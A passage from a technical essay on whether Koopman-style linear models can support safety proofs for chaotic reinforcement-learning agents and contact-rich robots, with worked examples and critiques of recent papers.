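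A safety proof based on the fitted matrix alone could be badly wrong. The matrix implies that cos(2πx) is zero from step four onward, so the proof would wrongly conclude that it never falls below −0.5. Adding the residual as a disturbance fixes this, but the disturbance must range from −1 to 1, so the model then allows cos(2πx) to take any possible value at step four. This is correct if the starting set is at least 1/16 wide, because the real states then cover the whole circle. But if x starts between 0.1 and 0.101, the real states at step four lie between 0.6 and 0.616, and cos(2πx) lies between −0.81 and −0.74. Following the interval directly through the nonlinear rule finds this range easily, so the failure here comes from the linear model rather than from chaos.

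### Averages can still be right

The same matrix predicts averages very well. Suppose x starts from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, wrapped around the circle. The model predicts that the average of cos(2πx) at step four is zero, and the true average is within 0.000004 of that. Individual trajectories have values from −1 to 1, but these nearly cancel in the average.

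For some chaotic systems, the fitted eigenvalues approximate Ruelle–Pollicott resonances, which determine how fast correlations decay. For example, the circle map that Herwig and colleagues studied has a resonance of size 0.75, which means that part of the correlation shrinks by a quarter at each step. For the doubling map and very smooth observables, the only resonances are 1 and 0, which are exactly the eigenvalues of the fitted matrix.

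*Orthogonal polynomial approximation and Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition in chaos* (2023) describes resonances as a kind of eigenvalue of the transfer operator that does not depend on the choice of function space. *EDMD for expanding circle maps and their complex perturbations* (Bandtlow, Just and Slipantschuk, 2023) showed that an EDMD-type method can compute these resonances for circle maps that stretch every small interval and have a convergent power series near each point. *Bridging the Gap between Koopmanism and Response Theory* (2024) warns that resonances are not eigenvalues on the usual space of observables, as in Herwig and colleagues' example.

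An engineer could use such a model to estimate how often an agent will be in a given condition, averaged over many runs, but not to determine whether a particular run enters a bad state.

### What unlimited data cannot settle

Colbrook and colleagues proved that, for some broad classes of systems, no algorithm can learn the spectrum of every system in the class. This holds even if the algorithm can look up the next state at any number of points, to any accuracy. The algorithm produces a sequence of estimates, each using a finite amount of data, and succeeds if the estimates converge to the set of λ that have approximate eigenfunctions.

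One of their classes consists of continuous, invertible maps of a disc that preserve area. The proof constructs a system to defeat whatever algorithm we choose:

1. Begin with a rotation whose angle varies with the distance from the center. Its spectrum is the whole unit circle.
2. Run the algorithm until its estimate includes a point near i, which it must do eventually if it works. By then it has looked at only finitely many states.
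3. Replace the system with a half-turn in distorted coordinates that agrees with all the data so far. Its spectrum is just 1 and −1.
4. Repeat the construction inside a smaller disc, and continue forever.

The resulting system is a half-turn in distorted coordinates, so the correct answer is 1 and −1. But the algorithm's estimates keep returning to a point near i, so they never converge. The argument also implies that no randomized algorithm can guarantee a success probability above 50 percent for every system in the class.

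The theorem concerns the full spectrum in the limit of unlimited data, rather than predictions over a fixed number of steps. It doesn't imply that half of all systems are unlearnable, or that forecasts are right half the time. A particular system may be easy to learn, and an algorithm may work on every system an engineer ever meets. The constructed system is also not chaotic, since every state returns to its starting point after two steps. It is hard to learn because finite data cannot reveal how sharply the map varies between the recorded points.

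A second class, smooth invertible maps of an interval with known bounds on their derivatives, has the same 50 percent ceiling. These maps need not preserve length, and the difficulty is distinguishing temporary from long-run behavior. In the constructed examples, every state except the left endpoint drifts toward the right endpoint. The rate at which the steps shrink determines the spectrum, and the construction keeps changing that rate as the state approaches the right endpoint.

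Colbrook and colleagues also showed when learning succeeds. The Solvability Complexity Index is the smallest number of successive limits an algorithm needs to solve a problem. For example, we might first let the number of snapshots go to infinity with a fixed dictionary, then let the dictionary grow, and finally reduce the residual tolerance to zero. The order matters, and when several limits are necessary, no general rule for increasing the data and the dictionary together can replace the separate limits.

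| What we know about the system | Limits needed |
|---|---|
| It preserves area or another measure, and we know how sharply it can change | 1 |
| Only how sharply it can change | 2 |
| Only that it preserves a measure | 2 |
| Only that it is continuous | 3 |

The first row covers the method that Colbrook and colleagues tested on the Duffing oscillator. This method also gives error bounds. The proof for the last row, which shows that two limits are not enough, uses systems whose states are the whole numbers.

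Even under the assumptions in the first row, a method that takes only one limit cannot distinguish true eigenvalues from continuous spectrum. One example is the map that takes a pair of angles (x, y) to (x, y + f(x)), where f never decreases. If f rises steadily, the only eigenvalue is 1. If f is flat on some interval, however short, there can be other eigenvalues, because all the states in that strip rotate at the same speed. Finite data cannot distinguish a flat stretch from a slightly tilted one. Colbrook and colleagues conclude that no single-limit method can determine whether such systems have the exact linear coordinates that Koopman autoencoders are trained to find. Approximate eigenfunctions with a measured residual are a more realistic target.

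Sorg (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Endpoint Koopman Spectral Computation* and calls exact eigenvalues "brittle". For example, if nothing moves on a circle, the only eigenvalue is 1. If the circle instead turns by a tiny irrational fraction of a full turn at each step, every state barely moves, but the wave with frequency k rotates k times as fast as the circle, so the eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle. Low-frequency waves still have small residuals for λ = 1, which correctly reflects how slowly they change.

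Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their adversarial systems might help explain hallucinations in large language models, because these models also generate text one step at a time and small changes to a prompt can produce very different outputs. They support this conjecture with no theorem or experiment on language models. Sensitivity to a prompt is also different from falsehood, since a model could give the same false answer to every version of a question.

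### Frequencies and coherent parts

For systems that preserve a measure, we can replace the list of eigenvalues with a spectral measure, which describes how an observable's energy is distributed over frequencies. In the extreme case of the doubling map, the later values of cos(2πx) are all uncorrelated with its starting value, so its energy is spread evenly over all frequencies, like white noise.

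Measure-preserving EDMD approximates this distribution by requiring the fitted matrix to preserve the size of every observable, which forces its eigenvalues onto the unit circle. In our example, the matrix can meet this requirement by sending frequency 8 back to frequency 1. The chain 1, 2, 4, 8 then repeats every four steps and gives the eigenvalues 1, i, −1 and −i, each with a quarter of the energy of ψ₁. Longer chains spread the energy over more points and approach the true even distribution. The forecasts are still wrong, because the four-frequency model predicts that every state returns to its starting point after four steps. According to Colbrook and colleagues, the spectral measure converges in at most two limits, or in one with time-delay observables, but the eigenvalues need not converge to the spectrum.

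Colbrook and Townsend instead compute a smoothed version of the spectral measure. Their method has proven convergence rates, which can be fast even for chaotic systems. They applied it to a protein molecule with a 20,046-dimensional state.

A system may also combine regular and chaotic motion, and we can try to separate the two. Colbrook and colleagues do this with the RAGE theorem from quantum mechanics. They follow an observable over time and measure how much of it lies in the span of a fixed dictionary. A part made of eigenfunctions stays in the span of those eigenfunctions, while a mixing part eventually leaves the span of any finite dictionary. In our example, the wave ψ₁ is inside the dictionary for only the first four of 100 time points, so its average share is 4 percent, and this falls toward zero as the recording gets longer. The recording length must go to infinity before the dictionary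 grows, because a large enough dictionary would contain all of a short recording.

They tested this on a simulated fluid in a square box with a moving lid, using 20,000 snapshots of the fluid's kinetic energy. The Reynolds number measures how strongly inertia dominates viscosity, and the flow becomes more irregular as it increases:

| Reynolds number | Behavior of the flow |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | Steady |
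| 10,000 to 15,000 | Periodic |
| 15,000 to about 18,000 | Several independent frequencies |
| From about 18,000 | A growing chaotic part, at first a few percent of the energy |
| 22,000 and above | Entirely chaotic |

At a Reynolds number of 19,000, the method extracted the remaining eigenvalues from a flow that also had a continuous spectrum. A linear model could forecast the regular part of the flow, which those eigenvalues describe, over long periods, with the chaotic part treated as a disturbance.

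The Lorenz system, a three-dimensional model of convection, has no regular part to extract, because the only eigenvalue on its attractor is 1, which belongs to the constant function. Colbrook and colleagues computed pseudospectra for the system and found them concentrated around the unit circle, as expected for a continuous spectrum.

Nonlinear elements can improve forecasts for chaotic systems. *KoopGen* (2026) uses neural networks to build a Koopman model and reports better long-term accuracy than existing methods on the Lorenz system and two higher-dimensional chaotic systems. Sensitivity to initial conditions still limits how far ahead such models can forecast accurately.

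### Treating the chaotic part as an input

HAVOK, which Steven Brunton and co-authors introduced in 2017, represents chaos as a linear system with an external input. It combines many delayed measurements into a few coordinates, fits a linear model to all but the last, and treats the last as the input. On the Lorenz system, this input is small most of the time and bursts around when the trajectory switches between the attractor's two lobes.

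We can do something similar with the doubling map by making ψ₁₆ the input. The linear model is then exact, but we have to supply ψ₁₆ at every step because the model can't predict it. In binary, the doubling map deletes the first digit of x and moves the others forward, so each step brings in a digit that is independent of the earlier ones. The input carries this new information. If the recorded data also supplied the input, a close match between a HAVOK model and that data is therefore weak evidence that the model can forecast. Colbrook and Townsend call the approach promising but note that it lacks convergence guarantees.

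For safety, a bound on the input may be enough. Suppose x follows the doubling map and drives a second coordinate:

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + 0.1 cos(2πx(t))

We cannot predict y far ahead, but the input never exceeds 0.1 in size. If y starts between −0.2 and 0.2, it stays there forever. The proof uses a linear model with a bounded disturbance and does not require predicting x.

### Are trained agents chaotic?

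Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the Lyapunov exponents of agents on seven simulated control tasks. They trained three agents per task with each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. For each agent, they perturbed 20 starting states by 0.0001 in every direction and followed the perturbations for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small.

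With no agent acting, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero on every task. SAC and TD3 agents made the three simplest tasks stable, with negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 agents had small positive exponents on those tasks. On the four tasks with walking or running robots, all three algorithms produced chaotic dynamics. In one example, changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the run clearly different after about 50 steps and changed the total reward.

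Young and Pugeault then trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the spread between several predicted futures. The table gives the largest exponent per step with and without the penalty. The middle column is calculated from the original exponent.

| Task | Original exponent | Steps for a gap to grow 10,000-fold | Exponent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 | 280 | −0.028 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 370 | 0.023 |
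| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 620 | 0.024 |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 55 | 0.065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 57 | 0.141 |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 68 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 270 | 0.028 |

The penalty reduced the exponent on six of the seven tasks but made only Pointmass stable. Average rewards stayed similar overall.

These results are evidence against Redman's assumption that a successful agent should not behave chaotically, although Redman studied different algorithms and mostly different tasks. The Dreamer V3 agents on Cartpole Balance earned 979 of a possible 1,000 points even though their exponent was positive. Their trajectories did not converge but stayed in a region with high rewards. As the example with y shows, we can sometimes prove that a system stays in a safe region without predicting where in that region it will be. Young and Pugeault's claim that chaos makes it impossible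 to guarantee safe and reliable behavior is therefore too strong.

### How to tell from data

With a simulator that can restart from any state, an engineer can repeat Young and Pugeault's test. The engineer should switch off the policy's random choices and the simulator's noise, or make them identical in both runs, since any differences in them would separate the trajectories anyway.

This is harder with only logged data. One option is to find pairs of recorded states that are very close and measure how fast they separate. If the system is chaotic, the gap plotted over time on a logarithmic scale rises in a roughly straight line until it is as large as the region the agent visits. Noise can also separate trajectories in a stable loop, but the gap then levels off at a size that depends on the noise. Close pairs are rare when the state has many coordinates, as with the walking robots, whose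 states have 18.

Two further tests use the fitted model. The first compares the sizes of the predicted and recorded observables, using data from after the agent has settled into its usual behavior. In the doubling map, the predicted size drops to zero while the recorded size stays at 0.71. The second repeats the fit with larger dictionaries. If doubling the dictionary extends the useful forecast by only a step or two, chaos is a likely reason, although a badly chosen dictionary or a noisy environment can have the same effect.

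An estimate of the exponent also helps choose how far ahead to check. With the Walker Walk exponent of 0.161, a measurement error of 0.0001 grows to 0.01 in about 29 steps. If 0.01 is the largest error the safety margin allows, a check based on predicted trajectories should cover fewer than 29 steps, then start again from a new measurement. The exponent is an average, so errors may grow faster from some states, and a proof would need to bound the growth from each state.

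## Can linear models handle contact?

Contact can separate two nearby states in one time step, while chaotic dynamics take many. When a robot's foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, and a tiny difference in the starting state can determine whether the impact has happened yet.

### Switches and jumps

Consider a ball moving toward a rigid floor at 1 meter per second. To keep things simple, ignore gravity and suppose the ball bounces back at the same speed. If it starts at height h, in meters, then 0.1 seconds later

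height = |h − 0.1|
velocity = −1 if h > 0.1, and +1 if h < 0.1

As a function of h, the height is continuous but has a kink at 0.1, because different equations apply before and after the impact. The velocity jumps by 2 meters per second. Engineers call a system hybrid if it mixes smooth motion with sudden changes.

Some jumps come only from a small difference in the time of impact. Balls that start at 0.099 and 0.101 meters have opposite velocities after 0.1 seconds, but two milliseconds later both are moving up, 2 millimeters apart. Other jumps are permanent. A robot whose toe just clears the edge of a step keeps walking, but it may fall if the toe is a millimeter lower. An agent that chooses between a few fixed actions can also cause jumps without any contact, since a small change in the state can flip its choice.

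### The smallest possible error at a jump

The Koopman operator can be defined even when contact makes the dynamics discontinuous. Its definition, (Kg)(x) = g(F(x)), only requires every state x to have a next state F(x), and *An operator-theoretic viewpoint to non-smooth dynamical systems* (2016) applied the operator to a pendulum whose state resets suddenly. O'Neill, Terrones and Asada (2025) therefore claim too much when they write, in *Koopman global linearization of contact dynamics for robot locomotion and manipulation*, that discontinuities generally rule out Koopman theory. Some function spaces do require more of F. For example, if we measure observables by their average size over a volume of states, F must not squeeze a set with positive volume into one with zero volume. A foot that lands and sticks can violate this, because landing takes a whole range of speeds to zero.

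Continuity is the real obstacle. If a lifted model has a continuous encoder E and a continuous decoder D, its forecast after k steps, D(AᵏE(x)), is a continuous function of the starting state x for any matrix A and any number of observables.

Suppose the true value jumps from 0 to 1 at some state c, where the model's forecast is p. The error is close to |p| just to one side of c and close to |1 − p| just to the other. These two numbers add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. The worst-case error is therefore at least half the size of the jump.

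The average error can still be tiny. Let x range over an interval of length 1, and let the model replace the jump with a straight ramp of width 0.001. The error is zero outside the ramp. Inside, it rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, which gives a mean squared error of 1/12 within the ramp. Over the whole interval, the root-mean-square error is

√(0.001/12) ≈ 0.009

Making the ramp a hundred times narrower reduces this to 0.0009, but the worst-case error is still 0.5. Testing may miss the problem, because with 1,000 random test states there is a 37 percent chance that none falls within the wider ramp.

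For a safety proof, the residual set W would have to include the error of 0.5. If the analyst uses the same W everywhere, this error loosens the prediction at every step, even far from contact. Methods that use a Lipschitz constant to fill the gaps between recorded states do not work here, because a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Joining the states before and after an impact

The argument above assumes that both the encoder and decoder are continuous. Katayama and Susuki (2024), in *Koopman Operators for Global Analysis of Hybrid Limit-Cycling Systems*, drop the assumption about the decoder. They use only observables that have the same value just before and just after a jump, which in effect glues the two states together.

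In their example, x₁ lies between 1 and 2, and the state follows

x₁′ = −x₁, x₂′ = −2x₂

Whenever x₁ falls to 1, the state jumps from (1, x₂) to (2, x₂ + 1). Their eigenfunctions, written with real numbers, give three observables:

c = cos θ, s = sin θ, w = x₂ − x₁²/3, where θ = 2π log₂ x₁

The angle θ is 0 when x₁ = 1 and 2π when x₁ = 2, so the jump doesn't change c or s. It doesn't change w either, because x₂ − 1/3 equals (x₂ + 1) − 4/3. Between jumps, the pair (c, s) rotates at a constant speed and w′ = −2w. The three observables therefore follow an exact linear rule through every jump.

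The discontinuity is now in the decoder, which has to switch from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2 as the angle passes zero. This is manageable for verification. If x₁ starts between 1.4 and 1.6, then after 0.4 time units some states have jumped and others have not. Decoding gives two ranges, 1 to 1.073 and 1.877 to 2. A neural network decoder with continuous activations would also output values between these ranges, with an error of at least 0.5 somewhere.

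Katayama and Susuki prove that such a linear form exists for systems that settle into a repeating cycle with jumps, as a robot with a steady gait might. Every trajectory must reach the impact surface and cross it at an angle rather than graze it. The jump must also be one-to-one, and the decay rates must satisfy a technical condition. These conditions suit cases where nearby trajectories make the same jump at slightly different times. They exclude cases such as a toe barely touching a step, where contact and a near miss lead to outcomes that stay apart and so cannot be glued together.

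The theorem doesn't show how to find the observables from data. *CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns a glued space from recordings. It treats unusually large changes between successive states as impacts and trains the encoder to give the states before and after each impact nearly the same vector. A further penalty stops the encoder from giving every state the same vector. The decoder is trained separately because it may have to be discontinuous. The dynamics in the learned space are a neural network, though, so an analyst can't use powers of a matrix. *Learning Continuous Neural Representation of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Teng, Liu and Sreenath, 2026) extends the approach to impacts with random outcomes.

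### Modeling contact as slightly soft

O'Neill and colleagues instead remove the jump from the physical model by treating the floor as a spring with damping, since real surfaces deform a little. The foot's momentum then changes quickly but continuously.

Soft contact also helps with the robot's actions. Their method, Control-Coherent Koopman, divides the state into actuator coordinates p, such as motor positions, and the remaining coordinates q:

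p(t+1) = f_p(p(t), q(t)) + B_p u(t)
q(t+1) = f_q(p(t), q(t))

The action u must enter the actuator equation linearly and must not appear in the other equation. The observables must include p, and the system without inputs must have a Koopman model that is valid for every actuator state the inputs can produce. The coordinates p and q must also be independent. Rigid contact violates this independence because a foot on a rigid floor ties the length of the leg to the height of the body.

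O'Neill and colleagues then derive a linear model with a constant control matrix, which they describe as involving no approximation of the control inputs. A small example shows that this is not true in general:

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 u(t)
q(t+1) = q(t) + 0.1 p(t)²

With the observables p, q and p², the model without inputs is exact. Their formula for the control matrix gives u no effect on p², because it treats p² as fixed when p changes. If p starts at 1 and u = 1 for ten steps, the real q rises by 2.19, while the model's q rises by 1. Dividing the time step by ten doesn't help (over the same period, the real q rises by 2.32 and the model's by 1). A fitted control matrix could do better on average, but the effect of u on p² depends on p, so no constant matrix is right for every p. This agrees with the theorem of Shang and colleagues on linear action terms.

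The model can still be accurate enough for control. O'Neill and colleagues use it for model predictive control. The controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part of the plan, then measures the new state and plans again, so the model's errors only have to stay small over one planning horizon.

They first tested this on a simulated rimless wheel with six spokes that motors can lengthen or shorten. Different equations apply when zero, one or two spokes touch the floor, and a single linear model with radial basis functions covered all three cases. The controller planned 20 steps ahead, each 0.01 seconds long. In one plan, the model correctly predicted that the wheel would go from one spoke on the ground to two and back to one. In ten 20-second trials, the wheel traveled more than 15 meters on average. Controllers based on ordinary DMD with control, or on a tangent approximation,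 could not keep it rolling consistently. When the wheel started at rest on two spokes, the controller rocked it back and forth until it had enough momentum to roll, although the reference trajectory contained no such motion.

The second test used a real robot finger that pushed a block across a table, with observables learned by a neural network. The finger either pushed the block steadily or shoved it and let it slide, depending on how the controller weighed effort against tracking error. When the finger started on the wrong side of a round block, it moved around to the other side without being given a sequence of contacts. In simulated pushing tasks, planning took 5.2 milliseconds on average. A bilinear model also predicted accurately, but planning with it took more than ten times as long.

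These experiments are good evidence that one linear model can be useful across several contact changes. They do not give a certified error bound, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of a finite model can build up over a forecast. The controller also corrects many errors by measuring the state again, and this correction is not available in a proof about a long forecast.

### What stiff contact costs

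Softening the contact turns a jump into a steep slope, and stiffer contact makes the slope steeper. If the ball from earlier weighs 1 kilogram and the floor is a spring without damping, the contact lasts π√(m/k) seconds, where m is the ball's mass and k is the spring's stiffness.

| Stiffness (newtons per meter) | Contact time | Starting heights for which the ball is touching the floor at 0.1 s | Steepest slope of velocity against height |
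|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31 ms | a 31 mm range | 100 per second |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 ms | a 3.1 mm range | 1,000 per second |

A floor that is 100 times stiffer therefore makes the transition ten times narrower. Radial basis functions must be about ten times narrower near the contact to represent it. The Lipschitz constant is also ten times larger, so a method that covers the gaps between data points needs points ten times closer together. With five coordinates, it needs 100,000 times as many points.

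To capture the contact itself, the model also needs shorter time steps. With ten steps per contact, each step is about 3 milliseconds on the softer floor and 0.3 milliseconds on the stiffer one. A 20-step plan covers only 6 milliseconds on the stiffer floor.

O'Neill and colleagues found in simulation that control gets worse above a certain stiffness. Very soft contact also causes trouble, because the actuator has to move a long way to change the force. They suggest choosing the stiffness deliberately, for instance by covering the tips of the spokes with a viscoelastic material. For verification, changing the real system to suit the model in this way is better than modeling a hard floor as soft, because if the real floor is much stiffer than the modeled one, the model's error near an impact can be almost as large as the original jump.

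### Learning from falls

A robot that is controlled well rarely falls, so its recordings contain few of the contacts that matter most for safety. Li, Abuduweili and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning and Lifting of Koopman Dynamics for Linear Control*, address this by collecting failures on purpose:

1. Record 60,000 short trajectories from a walking agent trained with PPO, and fit a lifted linear model.
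2. Use the model for predictive control, and have the robot track 3,000 reference motions with added noise.
3. Add recordings of failed tracking to the data, and add 100 observables to the model.
4. Fit the model again, and repeat until the robot no longer stays up longer.

The observables are the state itself and the outputs of a neural network. Li and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three four-legged robots and two humanoids, whose states have 35 to 53 coordinates. The models started with 214 to 535 observables. The table shows how long the robots tracked their references before failing, averaged over seven combinations of robot and terrain. The maximum was 200 steps, or four seconds.

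| Model used by the controller | Average steps before failure |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' growing Koopman model | 188.5 |
| Koopman model trained with a reinforcement learning procedure | 117.0 |
| Deep Koopman model with a linear control term | 82.5 |
| Nonlinear neural network | 35.5 |
| Deep Koopman model, affine in control | 25.0 |

Adding data mattered more than adding observables. On flat ground with two of the robots, the full method averaged 196.6 steps, compared with 100.9 without the additional observables and 53.1 without the additional data. Recording more of the PPO agent's normal walking did not help, because it repeated what was already in the data. The nonlinear network was not retrained on failures in the same way, so the comparison with it is weak evidence that linear models are better.

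Li and colleagues also prove that the model's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of observables, if the number of samples grows slightly faster than n. The proof assumes independent samples, but their recordings contain successive steps and depend on where earlier models failed. It also assumes that the size of the operator's i-th eigenvalue is at most a constant divided by i. A steady gait violates this bound, because its basic oscillation and all the harmonics have eigenvalues of size 1.

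Even if the assumptions held, the theorem would only limit an average error. The observables and the decoder are continuous, so if an impact causes a jump, the model can only approximate it with a ramp. Adding observables can narrow the ramp but can't bring the worst-case error below half the jump. The average survival time doesn't limit the worst case either. On rough ground, one of the humanoids averaged 162.7 steps, so some of its runs must have failed well before the four seconds were up.

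### A separate model for each contact

Another option is to fit one linear model for each contact mode, such as "left foot down" or "both feet in the air", and switch between them. The bouncing ball then needs no lifting, because its motion between impacts is linear, and so is the reset that reverses its velocity when the height reaches zero.

The difficulty is then in handling the switches. If the ball starts between 0.09 and 0.11 meters, the reachable set after 0.1 seconds has two pieces, both with heights between 0 and 0.01 meters, but one with velocity +1 and the other with velocity −1. Soon afterwards the ball has bounced whatever its starting height, and a verification tool can merge the pieces again. If it doesn't, the number of pieces can grow with every impact. A four-footed robot has 16 combinations of feet on the ground, which gives about a trillion sequences over ten steps, although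 most are physically impossible.

Each mode also needs its own residual bound. Near an impact, the model may predict contact slightly too early or too late, so the tool has to follow both modes whenever the error bound allows either. Making each foot's height an observable helps, because the boundary between modes is then a flat surface in the lifted space. Aspeel and Ozay's framework covers hybridization, which soundly combines the regions if all these bounds are proven.

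*Learning Koopman Representations for Hybrid Systems* (2020) presents three Koopman representations of hybrid systems and notes that removing the discrete mode variables makes learning from data computationally easier. One way to avoid explicit modes is to include contact indicators among the observables. Unlike the basin indicators of Pan and Duraisamy, these change along a trajectory. For the ball moving down at 1 meter per second, predicting the velocity one step ahead requires an indicator for h < 0.1, predicting it two steps ahead requires another for h < 0.2, and each further step adds one more. The analyst must also split the starting set wherever an indicator changes, which brings back much of the work of handling switches between modes.

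### What the hopper result says about unseen contacts

Conformal prediction doesn't require continuous dynamics, so it can handle contact without modeling the jump. Nath and colleagues observed 100 percent coverage on the simulated hopper, where the target was 99 percent. Their continuous model can't reproduce an exact jump, but the conformal margins can be wide enough to contain the resulting error.

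The ball shows why those margins have to be so wide in velocity. If a model predicts the bounce one step late, its velocity is wrong by 2 meters per second during that step, even if its height is almost right. The method calibrates a separate margin for each time step and coordinate, so the velocity margin can be wide around the impact and narrow elsewhere. If impact times vary between runs, the wide margins have to cover more steps.

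The hopper result is therefore evidence about contacts like those in the calibration runs. If the robot catches its toe in one run out of 200, there is a 61 percent chance that this never happens in 100 calibration runs, and the resulting sets might not contain the fall it causes. The 99 percent guarantee would still be correct, since it allows a failure rate higher than one in 200.

A new kind of contact, such as a slippery floor or an obstacle that was absent during calibration, changes the distribution of runs, so the guarantee no longer applies. The hopper experiment is also somewhat easier than a test with perfectly rigid impacts, because MuJoCo, the simulator Nath and colleagues used, models contact as slightly soft. A physical hopper on a hard floor could need much wider margins.
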